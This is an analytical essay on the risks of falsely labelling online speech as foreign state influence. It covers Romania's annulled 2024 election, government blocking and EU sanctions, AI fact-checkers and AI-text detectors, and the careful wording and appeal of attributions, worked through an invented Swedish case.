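Romania's annulment of its 2024 presidential election could be lawful even if Russia had no part in the campaign to promote Călin Georgescu. He had declared no campaign spending, although somebody had plainly spent money on promoting him, and a court can test that breach without naming a state. It is harder to judge whether the breach justified cancelling more than nine million votes, which could be disproportionate even if Russia ran the whole campaign. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law,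 concluded in January 2025 that a court should not annul an election on classified intelligence alone, because the public cannot verify it.

The Russian explanation still gave people a reason to treat Georgescu's roughly two million voters as the product of a foreign operation, although most of them presumably had reasons of their own. It may also have encouraged officials to ask for more than the law allowed. Between the first round and the annulment, regulators told TikTok that "all materials containing Calin Georgescu images must be removed", according to documents that the House Judiciary Committee obtained by subpoena. TikTok refused to take down private citizens' posts. In another case the authorities objected to content because it insulted the Social Democrats, one of the governing parties. The committee's account is partisan, but it quotes TikTok's correspondence. An order to remove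 every image of a candidate would cover posts by his critics as well as his supporters.

### Where matters stood in late 2026

The election authority barred Georgescu from the repeat election in 2025. Dan beat AUR leader George Simion in the runoff on 18 May with 53.8% of the vote, according to Democracy Reporting International's *323 murky accounts and one denied candidacy*.

On 6 August 2026 the High Court cleared the way for the trial of Georgescu, the mercenary leader Horațiu Potra and 20 other people for actions against the constitutional order (Dumitrescu, 2026, *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). The case concerns an alleged plan to stir up violence in Bucharest after the annulment, so neither verdict would show who ran the TikTok accounts or whether Russia interfered in the election.

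In November AUR published a 432-page report on the annulment, arguing that the accusation of Russian interference served as a "common language" for several domestic and European interests (Cristescu 2026, *Raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor*). AUR is right that the accusation was useful to its opponents. It also has its own reasons to want the matter closed, since the largest fake network TikTok found was promoting AUR.

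Dan has promised a report too. According to *Surpriză de la Nicușor Dan* (Popescu and Vochin, 2026), the report's subject had grown by August from the 2024 election to two decades of Russian hybrid operations. On 3 December he said it would set out Georgescu's connections with Russia, according to *Nicușor Dan* (Ionescu and Dinu, 2026). "Connections" is as vague as "Kremlin-backed", so the report's value will depend on whether it identifies who gave instructions or money to whom. Two years after the annulment, the public still does not have that evidence.

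### Blocking and sanctions elsewhere

People in countries with no contested election can also be wrongly labelled. In April 2018 the *Guardian* reported on a British government analysis that described an account called Ian56 as a Russian bot. The account had posted about 100 times a day for 12 days, often claiming that a chemical attack in Syria was a false flag. A person awake for 16 hours could do this by posting about once every ten minutes. After the report, the account's owner, Ian Shilling, gave a live interview to Sky News, which showed that he was not a bot but could not rule out that someone was directing him.

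During the farmers' protests of early 2021, India's government ordered Twitter to block about 250 accounts and posts, many of which used a hashtag accusing Prime Minister Narendra Modi of planning a genocide of farmers. Twitter blocked them on 1 February, including the accounts of *The Caravan*, a news magazine, and a large farmers' group, but restored them the same day. Within days the government sent Twitter a list of 1,178 more accounts that it linked to Pakistan or to supporters of Khalistan, a proposed Sikh state.

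The government based its first order on what people had written about the protest, and its next order, which concerned the same protest, on whom they supposedly worked for. Twitter blocked some of the accounts within India but refused to act against journalists, activists and politicians. Some of the 1,178 accounts may well have been run from Pakistan, but the government kept its evidence secret, as Indian rules on blocking require, so neither the protesters nor anyone else could tell which ones.

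The EU has gone further and sanctioned individuals. In October 2024 its member states created a sanctions regime for Russian destabilising activities, which covers people who plan, take part in or support information manipulation. In May 2025 they used it to sanction two German bloggers in Russia, Thomas Röper and Alina Lipp, and Hüseyin Doğru, a journalist in Berlin whose outlet, Red, allegedly had financial and organisational ties to Russian state media. In December 2025 they added Jacques Baud, a former Swiss colonel living in Brussels. In its published reasons, the EU described him as a regular guest on pro-Russian programmes and a mouthpiece for Russian propaganda.

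These reasons differ in kind. Alleged financial ties are evidence about who is behind an outlet. The reasons given for Baud concern opinions he expressed under his own name and where he expressed them. They include no allegation that Russia paid or instructed him, yet a newspaper reader who learns that he is sanctioned for Russian information manipulation will probably assume that it did. In both cases, banks must freeze the man's assets, and anyone in the EU who pays him without a permit is breaking the law.

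### Deception, direction and content

Much of the confusion in these cases comes from mixing three grounds for acting against speech: the speaker is deceiving people, a foreign state is paying or directing the speaker, or the content is harmful. The damage a false attribution does depends on which ground is used.

A platform can remove fake accounts without knowing who runs them, so wrongly identifying the state behind them need not affect the removal. American law protects much deception. The Supreme Court upheld the right to publish anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) and struck down a ban on lying about military medals in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Prosecutors therefore need to show more than deception, such as fraud or identity theft, both of which they alleged when they indicted the Internet Research Agency in 2018. These limits don't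 apply to private platforms, which are free to ban invented identities. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, including those from fake accounts.

**Foreign funding or direction.** In the United States, foreigners may not spend money to influence elections. A federal court upheld the ban in *Bluman v. FEC* (2011) but interpreted it as allowing foreigners to spend money on political issues. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work at a foreign government's request or under its direction to register and to label their material. It does not stop them from speaking, and it does not cover people who repeat a government's arguments unprompted. Since October 2025, EU rules have required political advertisements to name their sponsors and have barred most sponsors from outside the EU in the three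 months before a vote. The case for acting against speech because of foreign funding or direction depends entirely on attribution, so it fails if the attribution is wrong about who paid or gave the orders.

American courts almost never let a government suppress political speech because of its message, even if the message is foreign. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required people to make a written request before receiving communist propaganda mailed from abroad, because the requirement burdened Americans who wanted to read it. European law allows restrictions that have a legal basis, serve a legitimate aim and are proportionate. The EU banned the broadcasts of RT and Sputnik in 2022, and its General Court upheld the ban on RT's French channel, citing the Russian state's control of the channel, the channel's coverage of the war in Ukraine,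 and the temporary nature of the ban.

The foreign label is most dangerous when officials use it to switch the legal grounds for restricting speech. A government that could not lawfully block a hashtag for its message may be able to block its users by labeling them agents of Pakistan. Under the American approach, officials would have to show that the users were foreign agents, and could then usually require disclosure but not suppress the speech. The European approach lets governments respond faster to a real propaganda outlet, but it also makes it easier for them to rely on content instead of evidence of foreign direction, as the reasons given in Baud's case suggest.

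The House Judiciary Committee calls the Digital Services Act a censorship law, arguing in part that platforms will remove lawful posts to avoid large fines. House Judiciary Democrats' *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a reply to an earlier report from the committee's majority, describes the Act as requiring companies to remove illegal content, much as American law does for child abuse material. The Act targets illegal content, but its duty to reduce election risks also covers lawful posts, and the committee's worry about pressure to remove those posts is reasonable.

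### The cost of doing nothing

Covert foreign money also distorts domestic speech, and honest speakers can be among its victims. In September 2024 American prosecutors charged two employees of RT with secretly channelling nearly $10 million to a company in Tennessee, which paid popular conservative commentators to make videos. According to the indictment, two of the commentators were told that the money came from a wealthy European banker, who did not exist. The commentators' opinions were their own, but Russia had helped choose which Americans could afford to express their views full time, and their audiences had no way to know this.

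Paying voters can also decide a close vote. In October 2024 Moldova held a referendum on writing the goal of EU membership into its constitution, and it passed by about 10,500 votes. The country's police said beforehand that a network led by Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman based in Russia, had paid some 130,000 people to vote against it or to support pro-Russian candidates. If a tenth of them changed their vote from yes to no, the scheme cut the yes side's lead by about 26,000 votes, more than twice the final margin.

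Slow enforcement also has drawbacks. The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over the Romanian election in December 2024 and was still collecting evidence in January 2026, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). Two Romanian members of the European Parliament called that pace unacceptable.

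If Romania's judges had let the runoff go ahead on 8 December, the country might have had a president-elect before TikTok found most of the 27,217 accounts. They instead annulled the vote on evidence that was incomplete then and still is. A requirement to disclose who pays influencers, enforced during the campaign, would have exposed both the PNL's contract and Peșchir's payments while voters could still take them into account, without anyone having to name Russia first.

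Influence operators also accuse others of foreign interference. After Romania's repeat election, a network of accounts on several platforms claimed that Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, had swung the result by sending Moldovans with Romanian passports to vote, according to DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025). One video gave their number as 158,000. The accounts dismissed these voters as foreign, although they were Romanian citizens entitled to vote.

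## AI verification and public trust in foreign-influence labels

A Romanian who saw the video blaming 158,000 voters from Moldova could have asked a chatbot whether it was true. Four kinds of AI tool now commonly check such claims, or the posts and pictures behind them:

| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | A question, the post, and whatever a web search finds | A short verdict, sometimes with a source | Repeats false reports, or answers the same question differently each time |
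| Language model that screens posts for moderators | The post and a written policy | A category, often with a score and a reason | Judges wording without seeing who runs the account |
| Detector of AI-written text | The text alone | A score for how likely it is that a machine wrote it | Flags people who write plain or formulaic prose |
| Provenance data | A file with a signed record attached | Which device or program made or edited the file | Is lost in a screenshot, and doesn't cover the caption |

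These tools normally have no access to logins, payments or contracts, so they can at most report what someone with that access found about state direction.

### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Since March 2025, X users have been able to tag Grok, xAI's chatbot, under any post and get a public reply within seconds. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok or its rival Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the professionals matched one another 64% of the time. In a later version of the study, with 188 posts, a newer Grok matched the professionals almost as often as they matched one another (57.9% versus 59.3%). Across a larger set of posts, Grok and Perplexity directly contradicted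 each other about one time in seven.

These averages cover all kinds of posts, and breaking news is harder. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examines Grok's replies about an AI-generated video of a ruined airport, which drew 6.8 million views in June 2025. Users asked Grok about the video 353 times and got 312 replies. Before X displayed a Community Note (a correction that users write and rate), Grok accepted in 31% of its replies that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. If the replies were independent, two people asking the same question then had about a 43% chance of getting conflicting answers. After the note appeared, Grok cited it 67 times in rejecting the video.

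DFRLab also looked at whether Grok could tell if an account belonged to a state, the question that matters most for attribution. Grok called Daily Iran Military, whose profile described it as a commentary account, "the official account of Iran's military" in one reply and "not the official Iranian military account" in another. Two accounts are too few to give an error rate, but contradictory answers like these would be useless for deciding whom to accuse.

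The same problems returned in the 2026 war. On 5 March Musk encouraged users to fact-check posts with Grok. Three days later it misidentified footage of a fire in Glasgow as a fire in Tel Aviv, according to RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*. Full Fact's *Grok wrongly claims footage of Glasgow fire shows blaze in Tel Aviv* (2026) reports that it also called a real photograph of the Glasgow fire AI-generated. Grok identified genuine footage of burning drainage canals in Tehran as a 2017 Californian wildfire, and kept doing so after Nikita Bier, X's head of product, told it to revise the answer.

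Two tests from August 2026 seem to disagree. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. They did better than search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had published corrections. The choice of questions may explain part of the difference, because a chatbot can more easily debunk a well-known, widely rebutted propaganda story than a claim that one organisation has just checked.

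Readers often can't tell which kind of answer they have received. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 verification requests from January and February 2026. Only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest gave no evidence.

In their study, among questioned posts that got a true or false verdict, Grok rated 51.4% true, so users were doubting accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. X's notes can't help wrongly accused people by confirming that their posts are accurate. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes vouching for questioned posts, but X's rules allow it to display only notes that call a post misleading. Contributors could have publicly corrected the Israeli ministry's post about Motasem Dalloul, but they could not have added a public note to his own posts confirming that he was in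 Gaza.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Many detectors measure perplexity, which is how hard it is for a language model to predict each next word. Machine-written text tends to be predictable, but so does text by people with a limited English vocabulary, and the best-known error of these detectors is mistaking such people's writing for AI output. In 2023 researchers ran seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. The detectors labeled more than half of the essays as AI-generated, although they were almost perfect on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025).

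The researchers then asked ChatGPT to improve the TOEFL writers' word choice, which sharply reduced the number of essays wrongly flagged as AI-written, according to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Simplifying the American essays increased the number wrongly flagged.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 public detectors on academic manuscripts by non-native writers, along with versions that professional editors had corrected. The figures below are for manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, which people almost certainly wrote without such tools:

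| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Log-rank | 100% | 100% |

The same corrections made text look more human to one detector and more artificial to another. A 100% false-positive rate probably means that the tool's default threshold is unusable for academic prose. Binoculars looks excellent on false positives, but so would a detector that never flagged anything, so its recall matters too. The study leaves out commercial detectors, and one author works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

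Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, responded to the 2023 findings by saying that its false positive rate was significantly higher for non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. That may reassure universities, but it doesn't help with social media, where most posts are far shorter than 300 words. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) adds that a plagiarism checker can show the copied passage, while an AI detector gives only a verdict and a score, so the accused writer has nothing to rebut.

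Even when a detector correctly identifies a text as machine-written, that is weak evidence of foreign direction. A Polish nurse in Leeds might draft a complaint about her landlord in Polish and ask a chatbot to translate it into English. The text is machine-written, but the opinion is hers and no government is involved. Suppose an operation writes everything with a chatbot, and a detector flags 80% of its posts and 25% of posts by people like the nurse. The likelihood ratio is only 3.2. If one account in 1,000 belongs to the operation, a flagged post raises the probability that its account does from 0.1% to about 0.3%.

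### Screening models and provenance data

Moderators can have a language model sort posts according to a written policy instead of training a new classifier for every rule. Published error rates for the models that platforms use this way are scarce, but researchers have measured how models perform on similar tasks. Wack and Warren had Claude sort 100 of Grok's answers into true, false, mixed and declined. Claude agreed with each of two human coders 74% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 84% of the time. Nearly all the disagreements between Claude and the humans involved the "mixed" label, and when Claude and a human both chose true or false, they agreed at least 96% of the time.

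*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) used a smaller model, Gemma 3, to sort users' requests to Grok by purpose. Gemma 3's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognizing requests that belong to a category and excluding those that don't, averaged 0.767.

Neither job involved influence operations, but moderators face a similar middle category. Someone who sincerely repeats a foreign government's argument will use much the same words as a paid account, and the model has only the policy and the post to work from. When Liu's team tested a language model on a Chinese campaign, 12% of its flags were right, which shows how bad this can be when operation accounts are scarce. A model's fluent explanation of a wrong verdict may also make a hurried moderator less likely to overrule it.

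Provenance data records a file's history instead of inferring it. Camera makers, software companies and news organisations developed the C2PA standard, under which a device or program attaches a signed record of how a file was made and edited. Anyone can check the signature, and tampering with the file invalidates it. But most files have no such record, and taking a screenshot or uploading the file to some platforms removes it, so a missing record is not evidence of forgery.

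Ordinary metadata can also settle disputes about where a photograph came from. In August 2025, metadata and other sources confirmed that disputed photographs of malnourished children came from Gaza, as The National (2025) reported. But metadata about a photograph doesn't establish whether a state runs the account that posted it, since a state-run account can post an authentic photograph with complete metadata and a real witness can post one with no metadata.

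### How a wrong label comes to confirm itself

Chatbots that search the web can turn a false label into apparent evidence for itself:

1. Somebody publishes a wrong label.
2. Other users repeat it, and search engines index it.
3. A chatbot finds the label and includes it in an answer.
4. People cite the answer as independent confirmation, which gives the next search more to find.

The response to the Minab school strike is the clearest case of something close to a foreign-influence label. On 28 February 2026, a missile hit a girls' school in southern Iran and killed at least 160 people. Some X users claimed that footage from the school was old material reused as propaganda. Grok then told users that the video showed a 2021 attack in Kabul. RTÉ, citing the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat, reports that the false claims on X appeared to have shaped Grok's answer.

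The Indian fact-checking site BOOM documents one Grok reply that dismissed news of the strike because it came "only from Iranian state media". Grok also attributed the footage to Pakistan, but DW points out that images of the 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar look entirely different. On 1 March Grok told some users that the video was genuine. Its answers could therefore have made a person who filmed the wreckage look like a witness or a propagandist, depending on who asked and when.

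In July 2025 Grok misidentified a photograph of a girl seeking food in Gaza as one of a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014. AAP's *Grok gets it completely wrong with claims about Gaza girl photo* reports that people spreading the false claim cited Grok's answer as evidence. Grok gave the correct origin on 28 July but repeated the false one the next day.

About a week later, Grok's replies under a post on X led to false claims that another photograph came from Yemen, according to *False claims about Gaza photos based on mistake* (Atkinson, 2025). Hundreds of users reposted the error and drowned out those who had verified the pictures. After a third mistake of this kind, people accused a French lawmaker of spreading disinformation for sharing an authentic news agency photograph.

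Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies usually reach only small audiences, which limits the damage from most mistakes. In the Gaza cases, users spread the replies by copying them.

A chatbot's agreement is worth something only to the extent that it checked the claim itself. Suppose half of the labels of some kind are right. A chatbot copies the published label in a share c of cases, and otherwise checks independently and is right 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio of its agreement is (c + 0.8(1 − c)) ÷ (c + 0.2(1 − c)):

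| Share of answers copied | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a confirmed label is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 80% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 90% | 1.07 | 52% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

If the share is 90%, asking the chatbot is almost pointless, but the reader seldom knows the share because most of Grok's answers don't name a source. Asking a second chatbot adds little if it draws on the same pages or on the first chatbot's output. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, noted that ChatGPT had quoted Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, which had quoted Grok more than 1,000 times.

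People can also cite weak evidence for a correct label. In October 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found Russian deepfakes containing accusations of sexual assault against Sherrod Brown, a Senate candidate in Ohio. *Even Grok Admits That X Is Promoting Lies* (Unger, 2026) presented the chatbot as an insider confessing. The evidence was NewsGuard's investigation, and Grok's agreement could have come from reports of it, so it may not have been independent confirmation.

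Alethea found that Google had indexed fake articles from the cloned newspapers in the Doppelgänger report, and warned that chatbots, "especially Grok", risked citing them. It did not report any chatbot doing so.

AI chatbots can also spread accurate work. Between 28 February and 8 April 2026, Grok cited the Persian-language fact-checkers at Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages, often about the Minab strike, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). A survey that ASL19 cites found that 14.6% of fact-checking organisations block the crawlers AI companies use to read websites, and another 22.6% don't know whether they do. Blocking is understandable when others use a publisher's work without paying, but it leaves chatbots more dependent on sources that don't block crawlers.

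Community Notes could also become part of the loop. Indicator reports that their use fell after Grok arrived on X, and that by January 2026 automated contributors were writing about 18% of the notes X displayed as helpful. Because Grok cites notes, it could treat an automated contributor's mistake as evidence, though nobody seems to have documented a case.

### What labels do to belief

The best-studied labels are those that platforms put on openly state-run outlets, where the attribution is seldom in doubt. In an experiment described in The Jerusalem Post's *Labeling Facebook accounts as state media results in reduced engagement*, 1,200 American Facebook users saw posts with and without such labels. Labels on Chinese and Russian outlets made people less likely to believe, like or share the posts, but only if they noticed the label. Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels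 can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, found that labels on RT's election videos reduced the misinformation's effect only when YouTube's design made the labels hard to miss. Betzer et al. (2025) could find only two published studies before their own on whether these labels change how accurate a post seems.

Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, showed 2,049 people warnings credited to a platform, other users, fact-checkers or AI. All four reduced trust in false information, and the AI warnings were modestly more effective than the others. However, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, found that people believed true headlines less after a language model had wrongly called them false. A mistaken "state-backed" label would probably reduce trust in an honest account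 too, although these experiments tested headlines, not accusations against people.

Labels can change how people judge unlabelled posts. Wack and Warren cite an experiment in which labelling some false headlines made the unlabelled ones seem more accurate. By analogy, an operation that escapes detection may gain credibility when a platform labels others.

Political loyalty can affect how people respond to a verdict. In a preregistered experiment, Renault, Mosleh and Rand gave 1,592 Americans fact-checks written by chatbots. The fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional ones do. However, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to fact-checks they knew came from Grok, but not to those they knew came from Perplexity.

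### Seeing opponents as bots

People also apply labels themselves, and do so unevenly. In a 2021 experiment, Magdalena Wischnewski and colleagues asked 151 people to judge whether 24 Twitter accounts belonged to humans or bots. To participants who knew Twitter well, accounts they disagreed with seemed more bot-like than accounts they agreed with, whether or not the accounts were bots. Harry Yaojun Yan and colleagues ran a similar test that year with more than 600 Americans. Republicans were more likely to mistake conservative bots for people, and Democrats were more likely to mistake conservative people for bots.

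These studies were about automation, not foreign direction, but the bias would still help explain why the Yandex rumour spread so fast, since people who already half suspected AfD or Reform UK supporters of being bots would have needed little evidence to believe it.

### The liar's dividend

People who know about fakes may also believe a politician who calls a true story fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from such false claims, using five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal involving one of four politicians. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician blamed misinformation and either said that nobody can know what is true any more or accused opponents of a smear.

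For scandals reported in text, the first kind of statement raised support for the politician by 0.19 standard deviations in one study and 0.24 in its replication, and the second kind raised it by 0.15 and 0.21. In the first study, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. The statements mostly failed to raise support when the scandal was on video, though blaming opponents raised it by 0.14 in the replication. Claiming misinformation worked better than silence or an apology and at least as well as a plain denial. In a further experiment, a fact-check removed the gain.

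Surprisingly, the statements did not consistently make people doubt the scandal or generally lower trust in the media. Some participants seem to have accepted an excuse for supporting a politician without believing that the story was false.

None of the tested statements blamed a foreign state. Saying "This is a Russian operation" may work better, because it gives supporters an enemy and real operations do invent scandals, as they did with Brown, but it may work worse if people expect proof. Politicians with something to hide can also cite past wrong attributions when investigators name a real operation, and because of those errors, an honest politician who says "this is Russian" may sound the same as a dishonest one.

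### Operations, accusations and trust in elections

Several experiments suggest that telling people about foreign interference lowers their confidence in democracy. In 2020 Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks published experiments in which Americans read about foreign countries intervening in a US election. Participants were more likely to lose faith in democracy when the foreign power had backed the opposing party rather than their own. In 2024 Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch reported that indiscriminate warnings about disinformation lowered Americans' satisfaction with democracy and raised support for restricting speech.

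These participants read about interference but did not have to encounter it, so the experiments measure the effect of the news. Outside a laboratory, the effects of an operation and of news about it are much harder to separate, because most people learn that an operation exists only when somebody announces it. Audience figures can sometimes separate them. The Chinese posts about data centres that Linvill traced had almost no readers, while X's announcement about the bot farm drew millions of views, so any loss of trust came almost entirely from the announcement, even though the operation was real. In Romania, voters saw the TikTok campaign, the accusation against Russia and the cancelled election within a few weeks, and no survey taken afterwards could show how much distrust each one caused.

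An experiment could separate them by assigning people at random to four groups:

| | Reads no accusation | Reads an accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Sees ordinary posts | Baseline | Effect of the accusation |
| Sees an operation's posts | Effect of the operation | Effect of both |

This design would need about 3,100 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations on trust in elections from either the posts or the accusation. It would need about 12,500 to have the same chance of detecting whether an accusation changes the effect of the posts by that much, which is fewer than Schiff and colleagues recruited. None of the experiments described here used this design.

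Even this design would not measure whether true and false accusations affect trust differently. Participants can't tell the two apart when they read them, so both should lower trust equally at first. The effects would differ only after some participants learned that the accusation was false, and researchers would have to question everyone again after that to measure the difference.

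## Reviewing, correcting and withdrawing a label

Researchers can tell participants after an experiment that an accusation was false, but outside the laboratory somebody has to go back and check, and for most labels nobody has a duty to do so. Institutions can still catch many wrong labels before publishing them and correct some of the others afterwards.

An invented case shows what each control does. Residents of Norrby, an imaginary Swedish town, are arguing about a battery plant, and a platform has found 140 fake accounts taking part. A ministry has drafted this announcement: "Chinese state bots are behind the backlash against the Norrby battery plant."

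### Before publication

The simplest safeguard is to decide separately whether to remove the accounts and whether to name a sponsor. The platform is 97% sure that the same people run all 140 accounts behind false identities, which breaks its rules whoever they are. The ministry is only 50% sure that a government pays them. If removing a genuine account does twice as much harm as leaving a fake one up, removal does less expected harm than inaction once the platform is more than 67% sure. If naming the wrong state does nine times as much harm as silence, the threshold for naming is 90%. The platform should therefore remove the accounts today, and the ministry should not name China's government.

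Twitter's mistake over the 228 Venezuelan accounts would have done far less damage if the company had removed them without listing them as Russian. X had the same option in August 2026 because, as DiResta notes, it suspends accounts under an authenticity policy that doesn't depend on who runs them. But when a platform doesn't name the operator, the public learns less about who is trying to influence it, and the state responsible escapes blame.

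Acting on conduct has limits. In a test that Pamment and Smith describe, NATO researchers bought more than 50,000 fake engagements for €300 and reported the accounts to the platforms. A month later, 80% of the accounts were still active. A rule against fake accounts also wouldn't have caught the American commentators whom RT secretly funded, because they used their own names, and nobody can act in a case like that without establishing who paid.

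If the ministry still wants to name somebody, it should state its confidence in each part of the claim separately. Microsoft recommends words such as "probably" and "likely", and warns that its judgments do not imply proof. But a sentence like "Chinese state actors likely operated these accounts" applies one "likely" to several claims, so a reader can't tell which of them is in doubt. Separate figures show where the doubt lies, but they make the announcement longer, and critics will quote the lowest number.

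A second team should then argue for rival explanations, ideally before it hears the first team's conclusion. In the Norrby case, the logins lead to the office of a marketing company in Chengdu. Its clients include a provincial government and a battery maker that competes with the plant's owner. The second team estimates how probable each piece of evidence would be under each explanation:

| Evidence | If the government paid | If the battery maker paid |
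|---|---|---|
| Posting stops on Chinese public holidays | 90% | 90% |
| Posts compare the plant's batteries with a competitor's | 10% | 60% |
| Posts never mention Chinese politics | 40% | 80% |

If the two clients were equally likely to begin with, the odds that the client is the government are now 1 × 1/6 × 1/2, or 1 to 12, which is about 8%. The holidays don't change the odds, because the company's staff take them whoever is paying. The percentages are guesses, but writing them down shows where the teams disagree. The exercise takes analysts' time, and it can't help if the real client is one that neither team has thought of.

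When a label rests on a detector's score, the institution also has to set the threshold on accounts that investigators have audited on the same platform, because a cutoff that works on one platform can fail on another. Suppose investigators examine 100 accounts from each of three ranges of scores:

| Score | Accounts in this range | Operation accounts among the 100 examined |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 400 | 93 |
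| 0.90 to 0.95 | 900 | 58 |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | 5,000 | 11 |

Publishing every account scoring above 0.80 would give a precision of about 23%. An institution that wants 90% precision can use only the top range, and even there the true precision could be between about 86% and 97%. The audit takes 300 full investigations, and the stricter threshold leaves out roughly 1,070 operation accounts in the lower ranges.

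The Digital Services Act, as published by the Council of the EU, already requires the largest platforms to publish accuracy indicators for their automated moderation in each official EU language. Similar figures for newsrooms, campaigners and fan clubs would better show who gets flagged by mistake.

### Wording, evidence and reach

The verb in a label should match the strongest link that the evidence supports:

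| Wording | What it claims | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| "Posted from" | A location | Login records, once a VPN or foreign SIM card is an unlikely explanation |
| "Aligned with" | Agreement with a state's position | The posts themselves |
| "Linked to" | Some unspecified connection | Almost anything, so the label should say what the link is |
| "Run by" | A particular operator | Internal documents, account records, staff testimony |
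| "Directed by" | Instructions or control | Orders, or a contract that sets out the work |

Pamment and Smith explain that publishers also choose their wording partly to limit their legal liability, and that platforms soften accusations against governments and parties with phrases such as "individuals associated with". Because a vague phrase is hard to disprove as well as hard to sue over, it may protect the publisher at the expense of the accused.

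For each link, the publisher should release evidence that outsiders can check, or state that it is withholding the evidence. It should also separate what it found from what others told it. Graphika's report *From Russia with Blogs* did this by stating that the firm couldn't independently verify a platform's attribution to Russian military intelligence. That statement was easy to include, and it stopped readers from mistaking one investigation for two independent ones.

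A statement of reach needs a denominator, and it should mention the real people who got involved. In 2018 Facebook removed a group that an operation had created to organise a demonstration. Hundreds of real people had signed up to attend, according to Pamment and Smith. A reader who isn't told this might assume that everyone who signed up was an agent.

The ministry's draft can now be rewritten link by link. Each percentage assumes that the links above it are right.

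| In the draft | What investigators have | Confidence | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bots" | Stolen photographs, posts typed by hand | 99% | Accounts with false identities |
| (Implied) one network | Nine shared devices, 31 identical texts | 98% | The same people ran them |
| "Chinese" | Seven months of logins from one office | 95% | From Chengdu, China |
| (Missing) the operator | Two recovery emails on a marketing company's domain | 75% | Probably for a marketing company |
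| "State" | A client list, but no contract or payment | About 8%, if one of the two known clients paid | Client unknown |
| "Behind the backlash" | Under 3% of the posts, and a petition that came first | None | Figures on reach |

The announcement would then read:

> The platform has removed 140 accounts that used false identities to post about the Norrby battery plant. We are confident that the same people ran them from Chengdu, China. They probably worked for a marketing company there, but we do not know who paid for the posts. The accounts wrote 1,150 of about 41,000 posts under the main hashtag, and 1,020 of those posts received no likes. Residents had started a petition against the plant five weeks before the first account opened.

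The ministry doesn't name the company, because multiplying the first four percentages gives only about 69%. This version is less newsworthy than the draft, but the ministry could defend every sentence of it, and the residents could keep arguing about the plant without having to prove that they are real people.

### Appeals under the Digital Services Act

Suppose that one of the 140 accounts belonged to a Norrby electrician until the operators stole his password. As an EU resident, he has more ways to object than most people. The Act's articles, reprinted in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), give him these rights:

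- Under Article 17, the platform must explain a removal, suspension or demotion, including the facts it relied on, the rule it applied and any use of automated tools.
- Under Article 20, he has six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and software alone may not decide the complaint.
- Under Article 21, he can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified.

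The first step could already fail him, since the platform's explanation will go to the operators if they changed the account's email address.

*Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports European Commission figures showing that platforms overturned about 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested. The 30% doesn't measure how often platforms are wrong overall, because the people who complain aren't typical. If 50 of a platform's 1,000 account removals are wrong, and 40 of the wronged users and 10 actual operators complain, perfect reviewers would reverse 80% of the contested removals, although only 5% of all removals were mistakes.

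The independent bodies are newer. Eder, Russo and colleagues, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, count nine of them in eight countries. Users can go to one without complaining to the platform first, and don't have to pay the platform's costs if they lose, according to the Czech Telecommunication Office's *Out-of-court dispute settlement body*. The platform must engage in good faith but doesn't have to follow the decision. User Rights, a Berlin body that employs two of the article's writers, found that content ended up as it had recommended in nearly 90% of TikTok cases but about 13% of Meta cases.

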